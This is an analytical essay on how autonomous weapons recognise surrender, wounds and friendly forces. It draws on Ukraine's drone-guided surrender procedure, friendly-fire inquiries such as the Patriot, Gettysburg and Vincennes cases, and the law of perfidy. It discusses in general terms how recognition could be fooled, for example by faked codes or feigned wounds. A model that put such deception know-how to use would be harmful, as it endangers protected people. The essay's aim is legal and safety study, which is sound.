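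The replies seem right about the law. A soldier who keeps a wish to surrender secret has no claim on an attacker who can't detect it. They also suggest a workable design, in which the weapon treats every clear surrender signal as genuine. Some enemies would escape by faking surrender, but when the weapon is a small drone with no troops nearby, this does little harm compared with killing people who really have surrendered. The risk is greater when soldiers have to walk out and collect the prisoners, because a false surrender can draw them into an ambush.

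This design doesn't help with signals the software has never encountered, or with hands hidden behind a wall. Sparrow considers several ways around the problem:

- **Human permission:** A person approves each attack. This gives up the ability to operate without a radio link, and the weapon is then no longer autonomous under the standard definition.
- **Attacking only people who are firing:** They clearly haven't surrendered. But the enemy would learn to stop firing whenever the weapon came near.
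- **Surrender beacons:** Units carry a radio device that sends an agreed signal. Insurgents are unlikely to have one, and a soldier who had lost it could not surrender to a weapon that recognised nothing else.
- **Limited settings:** Users send the weapon only against targets such as ships or tanks, whose surrender signals are easier to recognise. Sparrow thinks this has the best prospects.

A heavy torpedo may run for up to 40 minutes after launch, and a ship that surrenders during that time may still be hit. Sparrow calls this a tragedy but not a war crime, because someone checked the target before firing. When a weapon searches a wide area for hours, nobody has checked whether a particular target has surrendered. If the weapon can't check either, its user may be denying people any chance to surrender.

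Sparrow describes three possible standards for how reliably an autonomous weapon must recognise surrender: the actual record of human soldiers, the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near-perfection. He doesn't choose between them. The first would be the easiest to meet, but nobody has measured how often soldiers miss a surrender, so even that standard has no numerical threshold.

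### Surrenders to drones in Ukraine

In November 2022, Ukraine released footage of a Russian soldier who threw down his weapon, raised his hands and followed a drone into captivity, according to Articles of War's *The “I Want to Live” Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender*. A Ukrainian spokesman told reporters that the surrender was unplanned, the Deccan Herald reported. Its success led the Ukrainian military to publish a procedure that December for surrendering to a drone.

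1. The soldier contacts the I Want to Live programme by phone or online. Meduza's *Ukraine General Staff posts Russian how-to video for guided surrender* (2022) reports that the coordinators then give a time window for the drone's arrival.
2. When the drone appears at the agreed place, the soldier faces it and raises both hands.
3. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge the surrender, a step described in Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023).
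4. The soldier follows the drone to Ukrainian troops. If its battery runs out on the way, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence tells the soldier to wait for another.

Because the surrender is arranged in advance, the operator already expects someone to surrender at that place and time, and raised hands only have to confirm it. The acknowledgement shows the soldier that the operator has understood. Troops at the end of the route can then search the prisoner and take custody.

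Some later surrenders had no reported appointment, and a drone delivered the instructions. Business Insider's *Video shows a Russian soldier surrendering by following written instructions* (2024) describes a soldier who already had his hands up when a drone dropped him a note with instructions to "follow the bird" across a field. 24 Kanal's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026) reports that three Russians near Pokrovsk followed a drone with a loudspeaker to Ukrainian lines in July 2026, after mortars had shelled their position. Russia has used the method too. *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, describes a drone guiding a Ukrainian soldier to Russian positions.

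Other reports involve armed robots. DroneXL (2026) describes an operation near Kharkiv in which Russian troops surrendered to explosive drones and a ground robot, with no Ukrainian soldier in the area. In October 2026, Kyiv said it had captured more than 250 Russians in an operation that used remotely controlled ground robots. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, note that CNN could not verify this. Some of the prisoners say in the Ukrainian video that they ran out of food, so hunger may have contributed as much as the robots to their surrender.

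These cases show that people can surrender to a machine when someone is controlling it. They are poor evidence of how often such surrenders succeed, because armies have more reason to publish their successes than footage of a drone killing someone with raised hands. None of the reports describes a weapon that recognised a surrender without a human operator.

Lawyers have also disagreed about whether ground troops can surrender to an aircraft, which can't take prisoners. During the Iraq war, US Apache crews killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that they couldn't surrender to an aircraft. Articles of War rejects that strict view and compares Ukraine's drone operator to a lone infantryman sent to escort prisoners. The drone doesn't need to be armed, since soldiers can surrender to an unarmed medic. This comparison relies on an operator who controls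 the prisoners. An autonomous weapon would need a substitute for the operator, such as a way to call for troops and signal other weapons not to attack people who had surrendered to it.

Part of Ukraine's procedure could be automated. A drone could play a recorded instruction to put down any weapon and raise both hands, then check whether the person complied. This resembles the challenge and response of IFF but has no secret key, so a soldier faking surrender could also comply. It would still turn an ambiguous posture into a clear signal. Anyone who was deaf, unconscious or too badly hurt to move would fail the test, so the weapon must not treat a lack of response as a refusal. A soldier might also distrust the recording, since the enemy can fake voices.

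### A person lying still

Suppose a drone finds a soldier in enemy uniform lying face down near some trees, with a rifle within reach. Its thermal camera shows a warm body that hasn't moved for a minute. The soldier may be wounded, hiding or faking an injury.

Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a wound protects a soldier from attack only if it leaves them unable to defend themselves, so a soldier who is hiding or pretending to be wounded is still a lawful target. The presumption of civilian status in Article 50(1) doesn't help when it is unclear whether a soldier is incapacitated, because it covers only doubt about whether someone is a civilian.

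An observation helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the others. The percentages below, invented to show the reasoning, give the chance of making each observation if a given explanation is true.

| Observation | Wounded | Hiding | Feigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soldier stays still when the drone flies low | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| The soldier is lying in the open, although cover is close | 60% | 5% | 60% |
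| A warm patch spreads on the ground beside the body | 40% | 2% | 2% |

If the three explanations are equally likely at first, seeing that the soldier is still barely changes their probabilities. The chance that the soldier is wounded becomes 70/(70 + 80 + 90), or 29%. Watching for another ten minutes adds little, because a soldier who is hiding or pretending also has good reason to keep still.

Lying in the open nearly rules out hiding, but leaves wounded and feigning equally likely at 48% each. The warm patch, which could be blood, separates those two. If the drone observes both, and they are independent for each explanation, the chance that the soldier is wounded rises to

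(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.02) ≈ 95%

If no patch appears, the chance that the soldier is wounded is still about 36%, since a wound may bleed internally or into clothing. An enemy who learned about the test could fake the patch by pouring out warm water. If 30% of pretenders did this, the chance that a patch indicates a real wound would fall from 95% to 57%. Earlier video would be harder to fake on the spot. If the drone had recorded an explosion beside the soldier just before the fall, a wound would be much more likely, though the soldier might drop and play dead after a near miss.

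None of this shows whether the soldier can still fight. To find out, the drone could ask the soldier through a loudspeaker to push the rifle away. Compliance would be good evidence of surrender, which protects the soldier, wounded or not. Reaching for the rifle and aiming it would be evidence against surrender. No response would leave the question open.

While the drone waits for these observations, it uses up its battery and may be shot down or lose its radio link. A hiding soldier may report the position of nearby troops or open fire on them. A minute's delay could get someone killed if the troops are 50 metres away, but would probably do little harm if they are five kilometres away. A wounded soldier may bleed to death in the meantime unless the drone can call for help.

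The type of weapon matters too. *Bombs, Bots* suggests that a weapon that can't recognise the wounded might still be lawful if it makes a single strike, because it can't come back and kill the people it has injured. That holds for one munition used alone, but if a second arrives a few minutes later, people wounded by the first may be lying in its path, and it may have no record of the explosion that would explain why they aren't moving.

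## What records of mistaken attacks show

Armed forces often misidentify targets even when nobody is trying to deceive them. The best records are of attacks on their own side and on airliners, because governments investigate those deaths closely. In many of these cases, a genuine cue to the target's identity was missing or never reached the person deciding whether to fire. An enemy who fakes cues adds to these errors.

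### How common friendly fire is

Friendly fire caused 24% of US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. The Office of Technology Assessment lists several reasons the share looked so high: few Americans died, nearly all the rounds in the air were American, and US tank rounds made of depleted uranium left undeniable evidence. Where good records survive from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, friendly fire accounts for 12% or more of casualties, compared with the 2% that military writers had often given as the usual share. The office thought 15–20% might be normal.

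These percentages depend partly on how many people the enemy kills, so they don't measure how often soldiers misidentify a target. Thirty-five deaths from friendly fire make up 24% of the total if the enemy kills 110 people, but only 3% if the enemy kills 1,000. When a force gets better at surviving enemy fire, friendly fire's share of its deaths rises even if its soldiers identify targets as accurately as before.

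The US Army sorted 58 direct-fire incidents, in which the shooter aims at a visible target, from the same three earlier wars by cause. It attributed 45% to poor coordination, 26% to misidentification and 19% to inexperience. The causes of the remaining 10% were unknown.

The 26% probably understates the role of misidentification, since each incident has only one label. When a unit strays into another's field of fire, the label may be "poor coordination" even though somebody also mistook friends for enemies. In November 1758, troops under George Washington, then a British colonel, had just driven the French off a hill in Pennsylvania when a second British detachment heard the shots and came to help. It was dusk and foggy. Each detachment apparently mistook the other for the French, and between 13 and 40 men died.

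Better navigation and radios can therefore prevent some fratricide without improving recognition. In 1993, US tanks costing millions of dollars still had no compass. Waiting longer before firing would also help, since in many of the Gulf War cases a crew fired quickly although it was in no immediate danger. A weapon with no crew aboard has even less need to hurry. But the Office of Technology Assessment warns that very strict rules on firing can let the enemy kill more soldiers than the rules save from friendly fire.

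### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The US and its allies had deployed about 60 batteries to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and none did any damage. The batteries were not assigned to shoot down aircraft, but their crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a battery's radar.

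The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a Royal Air Force (RAF) board of inquiry found. Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by features including their flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired, killing the pilot and navigator. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

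The Tornado did not answer because its transponder had a fault, most likely in the power supply, that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. Crews had a procedure for returning with a broken transponder, but they could use it only if they knew about the fault.

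Other safeguards failed too. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simple unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board thought this might be because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The missing equipment also left the crew without a wider picture of the air traffic, which might have shown them that the "missile" was a returning jet. If the transponder had lost all power, Mode 1 would presumably have failed along with Mode 4.

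Estimates of a weapon's safety depend on whether its safeguards fail independently. Suppose three safeguards each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If the second always fails when the first does, and the third remains independent, all three fail together one time in 100. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, studied the Tornado case using a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson for finding unsafe interactions between parts rather than a single broken part. The paper criticizes ordinary risk calculations for, among other things, treating the events that start an accident as independent.

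The American and British investigators emphasized different causes. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, blamed the transponder. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed eight contributory factors, including the software's criteria, the rules themselves and the crew's training. The British account is more useful to a weapon designer because it explains how one failed transponder could lead to two deaths. Real missiles never answer an IFF query, so the software treated the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile.

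Less is public about the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18 that a Patriot battery shot down on 2 April, killing its pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's full findings are classified, and the board warns in its public summary that the data are often too limited to establish exact causes. In a third incident, the pilot of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, apparently mistaking it for an enemy anti-aircraft system.

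The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war. This surprised nobody, since it had also done badly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that no one had pushed through a thorough repair. The board also criticised the way Patriot operated. The system was largely automatic, which makes sense against a heavy missile attack that leaves no time for discussion. But in 30 days the crews faced nine enemy missiles among about 41,000 coalition sorties. The section on error rates calculates how that ratio affects a system that is usually right.

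### Why the crews trusted the software

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the war. Nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were fratricides. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre worried that operators had an "absolute trust in automation" and asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out why. Hawley's team read the investigation files, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

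They traced the problem to years of decisions. As engineers automated more of the system, the operators were left with whatever the software could not do, and nobody properly worked out what that job involved or whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Upgrades did not fully fix this, and the crews' training never warned them about it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 then strengthened a culture of firing early and trusting the system without question. Crews practised routines instead of judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

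Hawley calls the result automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine's recommendations. The report puts little of the blame on the crews because they were doing what the Army had taught them. The account is persuasive, but it comes from a study of two shootdowns after the event. We can't tell from it how many fewer mistakes a better-trained crew would have made, or how many real missiles a more sceptical crew would have let through.

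Both Hawley and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. That helps only if the operators have information the software lacks. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have refused to fire, but they had a minute, a symbol on a screen, and an IFF display that matched it. To overrule the software sensibly, they would have needed a second source of information, such as the list of returning aircraft that their missing radio equipment might have given them. An operator supervising a drone through the drone's own camera also largely lacks a second source.

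### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed its target after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The cruiser targeted a third jet but did not fire. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile.

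The Navy published its investigation in December 2025, with parts blacked out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times quote it at length. The ship had several ways of identifying the jets, and almost all of them had problems.

| Means of identification | Its condition |
|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults for weeks, some of which stopped replies from displaying properly |
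| Link 16, a data link that shares aircraft positions | Degraded for weeks, and down for about three hours earlier that evening |
| The cruiser's main radar | Reduced coverage until shortly before the firing, while a helicopter landed |
| A radar aircraft overhead | Trouble with its own radar |
| The air-defence plan | Never fully approved, and not sent to every unit involved |
| The record of returning aircraft | Observers on the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed |

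According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

Unlike the Tornado's fault, which was in the aircraft, this one was on the ship. The pilots could have done nothing about it, since even a perfect transponder is no use if the ship's equipment does not show the reply. The operator cannot tell a broken interrogator from an aircraft that does not reply. One remedy is to query a known friend at regular intervals and to disregard missing replies whenever that test fails. The RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended something similar, a live IFF check with every aircraft after take-off. An autonomous weapon could run such a test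 before it left friendly territory, but would have trouble repeating it later.

People could hear the aircrew over the radio, a protection that a missile in flight cannot give. A call of "Stop shooting at us" came through, but the officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

The investigators held the cruiser's captain responsible and judged the decision to shoot wrong given all the information available, although he had a poor grasp of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group as causes, but does not list the equipment. Yet a Navy officer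 told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board", not confined to cruisers, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting the ships' Aegis combat system.

### Two cases from 2026

The war between the United States and Iran has produced two more cases, and so far the public knows much less about them.

On 2 March 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated the same day that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), in a version updated in September or later, still lists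 all three jets as destroyed by friendly fire.

The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with the initial reports, wrote more specifically that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets with three missiles. TWZ (2026) could not confirm this but found it plausible, partly because everyone survived, which suggests small missiles. If the account is right, a trained pilot mistook three friendly jets for enemies, one after another, in daylight shortly after seven in the morning. That would show that having a person in the cockpit does not always prevent this kind of error.

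The second case is the loss of a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The first explanations conflicted. On 5 December, *US F-16 likely shot down by Iranian missile near Hormuz* (i24NEWS, 2026) carried a report blaming Iran. A semi-official Iranian news agency also credited Iranian air defences, but Iran's military said American fire had hit the jet. A day later, CENTCOM announced a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", as quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The pilot was in good condition.

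That wording leaves open whether a missile hit the F-16 or whether anyone fired one. An anonymous US official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The full investigation is still under way. The Pentagon also announced that it would now use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

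In both cases, as in the Gettysburg incident, drones or missiles were attacking, friendly jets were flying in the same area, and the defenders had good reason to expect another attacker at any moment. Neither case yet provides evidence about software or spoofing.

### Two airliners

Armed forces have shot down airliners, even though airliners should be the easiest civilian objects to recognise. They are large, follow published routes, and broadcast their identity.

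On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The crew mistook the Airbus for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with recordings from the ship's Aegis system. The crew had reported that the aircraft was descending and sending a military code, but the recordings showed it climbing steadily in its assigned airway and sending a civilian code.

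The investigators thought the military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had apparently left the IFF equipment aimed at the airport after the Airbus had moved on, so a reply from a plane on the ground seemed to come from the Airbus. They attributed the false reports of a descent to stress and to the crew interpreting the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

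The crew in 1988 misread a system that was right, whereas in the 2003 Patriot cases people trusted one that was wrong. Software that used only the recorded data might well have spared the Airbus. But military aircraft can also send civilian codes, so a weapon that always trusted those codes would be easy to deceive. The crew had a legitimate reason not to treat the code as proof, but their mistake was about the altitude, and that data had not been faked.

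The Vincennes also radioed warnings, most of them on a military distress frequency that airliners don't receive. The International Civil Aviation Organization concluded that the pilots either were not listening to the civilian distress frequency or did not realise that the warnings on it were meant for them. The ship's crew took the pilots' silence as a sign of hostility. Any autonomous weapon that calls on people to stop, turn back or raise their hands could make the same mistake.

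On 8 January 2020, Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation, but had not closed its airspace. In their final report, published in March 2021, Iran's accident investigators found that the crew of a mobile air-defence unit had failed to realign the system with north after moving it. Its directions were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be flying towards the city. The operator reported a target, but the message did not reach the command centre, and he fired two missiles without the required permission.

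A misaligned radar can track an object accurately and still give it the wrong direction and heading. Similarly, a weapon with a spoofed satellite receiver assigns the wrong location to what its camera detects. An airliner's own equipment can't correct either error.

Iran's report needs more caution than the other official findings here because Iran was investigating its own forces. A Canadian government team found in 2021 that the report left the most important questions unanswered, including why the airspace stayed open. The team also found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown.

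### When an enemy passes for a friend

Mistaking an enemy for a friend leaves fewer traces than the opposite error, because the defender does nothing. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three US soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. In the first days, anonymous US officials told reporters that the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at about the same time. Within weeks, the press reported an early military assessment that the drone had probably flown too low for the base to detect, but many later accounts still repeat the first explanation. A better IFF system would help if the defenders misidentified the drone, while a better radar would help if they failed to detect it.

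Pearl Harbor is a firmer example. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two US Army privates at a radar station in Hawaii detected a large formation of aircraft approaching from the north. They telephoned the information centre, where the officer on duty knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California and told them not to worry about it. The formation was the first wave of the Japanese attack. The aircraft happened to arrive when the Americans were expecting their own, and nobody had faked a friendly signal. An attacker who knows when friendly aircraft are due can deliberately arrive at the same time.

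### What carries over to civilians

Broad target profiles, unnoticed faults, safeguards that fail together and crews who expect an attack are all problems on the attacker's side, so they endanger a farmer on a tractor as much as a pilot. The remedies help civilians much less, because most civilians on the ground can't carry transponders, file their routes in advance or call over the radio when fired on, as friendly forces can. Their safety therefore depends on what the weapon can recognise without their help.

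Better IFF could even make things worse for civilians. A force confident that its own vehicles will respond has less to fear from firing at those that don't, which include all civilian vehicles. The records here do not show that this has happened, but a commander who measures success only by fratricide would have no way of noticing it.

The other large difference is that mistaken attacks on civilians are harder to count than those on friendly aircraft. The false-hostile rate is the share of friendly or protected targets that a system labels as enemy. Calculating it requires knowing how many such targets the system met and how many it mislabeled. For the Patriots in 2003, investigators had at least a rough idea of both, because air forces log their sorties and notice when an aircraft fails to return. Nobody logs the civilians who pass under a drone. When a drone strike kills civilians, the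 attacker may record them as enemies and stand by that record, as US officers did after the 2010 strike on a tracked phone in Afghanistan.

Armies also have strong reasons to prevent fratricide, because the victims are their own people. Yet poor Mode 4 performance went uncorrected through many exercises before the 2003 war. Errors that kill only civilians on the other side are likely to get even less attention.

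The fratricide figures can't show whether a weapon's false-hostile rate is higher for civilians than for friends. Many of the fratricides above happened within minutes, to fast aircraft flying towards people who thought they were under attack. A drone watching a village often has time to wait and look again, and civilians on foot don't resemble a missile the way an approaching aircraft can. To find out, a force could keep the sensor recordings of everything its weapons examined, including what they did not attack, and have people who were not involved in the attacks check a random sample.

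## When deceiving a weapon is unlawful and who answers for the harm

Most deception in war is lawful. An army may hide its tanks under netting, build dummy tanks, and broadcast false orders for the enemy to overhear. The law mainly forbids deceptions that exploit the enemy's willingness to obey the law, such as pretending to surrender and then opening fire. States wrote these rules with human victims in mind, and lawyers now disagree about whether this main prohibition applies when a deception fools only a machine.

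### The elements of perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a worked legal example from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, breaks the rule into four conditions:

1. The deception relates to a protection that the law of war specifically provides.
2. It invites the adversary's confidence in that protection.
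3. The deceiver intends to betray that confidence.
4. An adversary dies, is injured or falls into captivity as a result.

The article gives four examples: feigning surrender or a wish to negotiate under a flag of truce, feigning wounds or sickness, feigning civilian status, and feigning protected status by using the signs, emblems or uniforms of the United Nations or of states outside the conflict.

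Some tricks seem underhand but do not meet the first condition. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, find no rule against disguising an armed drone as a bird, because the law of war gives animals no special protection. An enemy who ignores the drone does so because it looks harmless, not because they believe the law protects it.

The fourth condition excludes damage to property. Suppose a truck sends an ambulance's code, drives up to an unmanned gun and blows it up without hurting anyone. Article 37 doesn't cover this, although other rules may. The harm must also follow closely from the deception. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential 2017 study by legal experts on how international law applies to cyber operations, gives the example of a unit that offers by email to surrender and then ambushes the soldiers who come to accept. Price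 (2020) explains in *Perfidy in Cyberspace* that this is perfidy even if none of those soldiers knew about the email, because the person deceived doesn't have to be the person killed.

The United States reads the fourth condition more narrowly, accepting that killing or wounding by perfidy is unlawful but not that capturing someone that way is. In 2008, Colombian government forces posing as a humanitarian organisation arrived in a white helicopter, freed hostages held by the FARC rebel group and captured two rebels. The treaty's wording would cover a capture like this in a war between states, but the American version would not.

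Article 37 doesn't mention attempts either. According to an ICRC commentary, the ban includes them, but the Tallinn experts were divided. Corn (2023) argues in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* that attempts should be unlawful, so that the rule deters people from feigning protection. Watts (2014) argues more broadly in *Law-of-War Perfidy* that states have narrowed the ban until it no longer does enough to preserve good faith between enemies.

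Additional Protocol I applies to wars between states. The law is less settled for civil wars, though the ICRC considers perfidy unlawful there too under customary international law. Some of the clearest recent examples come from such conflicts, as in January 2011, when Iraqi insurgents used an ambulance to bomb a police station in Diyala province, killing five people.

### Ruses, emblems and uniforms

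Article 37 also permits ruses, which it defines as deceptions that break no rule of the law of war and don't invite trust in a legal protection. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. A trick that isn't perfidy can still be unlawful if it breaks another rule, most often Article 38 or 39.

Article 38 bans improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and the other protective emblems, signs and signals that the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol provide for. It also covers the flag of truce and the emblem of the United Nations. Unlike the perfidy rule, this ban applies even if no one is harmed. In Price's example, a force that sends a few soldiers forward under a flag of truce solely to delay the enemy has misused the flag but has not violated Article 37.

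Article 39 bans all use of neutral states' flags, insignia and uniforms. It bans using the enemy's during attacks or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations. The United States applies the ban on enemy flags, insignia and uniforms only to combat. Under this reading, soldiers could wear enemy uniforms to get past a checkpoint as long as they didn't fight in them.

These rules permit many ways of deceiving recognition software. Henderson and colleagues note that no rule requires armies to mark their land vehicles. An army may also use a captured tank immediately if it removes the enemy's markings. A weapon that recognises tanks by shape might then mistake the captured tank for a friendly one, but the army using it would have done nothing unlawful.

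### False codes in the air and at sea

The most direct guidance on false codes comes from a manual on air and missile warfare by HPCR (2014), a research programme at Harvard. The manual is not binding, but it is an attempt to restate existing law. It lists false military codes and false electronic, optical and acoustic signals as lawful ruses, unless they imitate distress signals, use protected codes or give a false impression of surrender. Feigning the status of a medical, civilian or neutral aircraft is perfidy when the other conditions are met. Misusing a distress code is always unlawful.

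A bomber may therefore relay a friendly aircraft's IFF answer to get past air defences, but it may not send an airliner's transponder code and then attack. The manual doesn't mention IFF by name, but an IFF answer is a military code in the ordinary sense.

Warships have more freedom to deceive. By long custom, a warship may fly a false flag, even a neutral one, if it raises its own before opening fire. The San Remo Manual, a 1995 restatement of naval law that Henderson and colleagues quote, forbids warships to pose as certain vessels, including hospital ships, passenger ships carrying civilians, and ships on humanitarian missions. It also treats an attack launched while feigning distress or surrender as perfidy. The list of forbidden disguises does not include ordinary cargo ships. By analogy with the flag rule, a warship could probably broadcast a cargo ship's AIS number while approaching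 an enemy, but would have to stop before attacking.

This analogy is awkward because a crew can see a flag come down, but a missile launched from beyond the horizon may arrive before anyone notices that a radio identity has changed. The third manual, Dinstein and Dahl's *Oslo Manual on Select Topics of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), covers who is responsible when an enemy interferes with a remote or autonomous weapon, but its rules on these weapons don't cover false codes.

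### Does a machine have confidence to betray?

Price begins by imagining an attack on officials who have internet-connected pacemakers. The enemy sends malicious software that the pacemakers accept as an update from the manufacturer, and some of the officials die, although no human has believed anything false. Most of the Tallinn experts thought a similar case would be perfidy. A minority disagreed because they thought confidence "presupposes human involvement".

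Price, a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, sides with the minority because the treaty refers to leading an adversary to *believe* something, and software has no beliefs. The adversary must also be human, since nobody can kill or injure an object in the legal sense. Two later legal texts, the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime and the US law on military commissions, support this reading by requiring the deceiver to have invited the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

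Price also argues that the rule *should* stay limited to people. It exists so that enemies can still negotiate and people who are out of the fight are protected, and protecting armies' trust in their own computers would serve neither purpose. The law already lets an army use the enemy's passwords, because armies are expected to guard them. A wider rule would also be unworkable online, where nearly all infrastructure is civilian and any hidden program has to look civilian.

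The difficulty with Price's view is that tiny differences in design can decide whether a killing is perfidy. The attack is perfidy if the pacemaker's owner has to approve the update on a phone, because a person has been deceived, but not if the pacemaker accepts the update automatically. Price admits that this looks arbitrary, but replies that the wrong is deceiving a person, not killing an official who was a lawful target anyway.

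White, Kwik and Velenczei take the opposite view in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that sends recognised humanitarian codes and moves like a medical evacuation. An automated defence system classifies it as medical and holds fire. Minutes later the convoy launches loitering munitions that kill people. The three argue that a machine relies on a signal if the signal causes it to act as the law requires. On this functional reading, the convoy's operators have committed perfidy.

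Kwik, one of the three, had recently thought otherwise. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), he preferred, as a preliminary thought, the view that Article 37 refers to a human and that machines are "just executing their programming".

The functional reading is more convincing for weapons than for pacemakers, which don't check whether anyone is protected under the law of war. A weapon that spares ambulances is carrying out its commander's decision to obey that law, and a false code exploits that decision. Price's point about civilian infrastructure is also weaker on a road, where a tank can move without looking like an ambulance. But the functional reading still stretches the meaning of "believe", since the commander may never have known that this particular convoy existed.

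The dispute over whether perfidy requires deceiving a human matters less when someone is supervising the weapon. If an operator sees the label "ambulance" on a screen and decides not to fire, a human has been deceived, so both readings can lead to the same result. But the deceiver usually can't tell whether an operator is watching. If perfidy does require deceiving a human, the same false code may be a war crime when used against a supervised weapon and a lawful trick when used against an identical-looking weapon that no one is supervising.

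### Does this penalise the side that obeys the law?

White and colleagues support their reading with what they call a compliance paradox. The better an army's weapons are at respecting protected status, the easier they are to exploit by faking that status. If this deception were lawful, armies would have a strong incentive to make their weapons ignore protective signals.

Faking a medical signal puts the side that is trying to comply with the law at a disadvantage. Suppose one army's drones spare every vehicle that sends a medical code, while another's ignore the code. An enemy truck sending a false code gets past only the first army's drones. That army can't lawfully respond by attacking everything that sends the code, because it still has to distinguish real ambulances from false ones.

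It is less clear how much calling the act perfidy would help. The truck gets through either way, so the label matters only if the threat of punishment or condemnation deters some deceivers. That threat has been weak. Perfidy has been a codified war crime since 1907, but *Chapter 11* of a Cambridge textbook on the law of armed conflict describes it as seldom prosecuted. The Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service, records one of the rare cases, in which the Supreme Court of Nigeria held that rebels must not feign civilian status during military operations.

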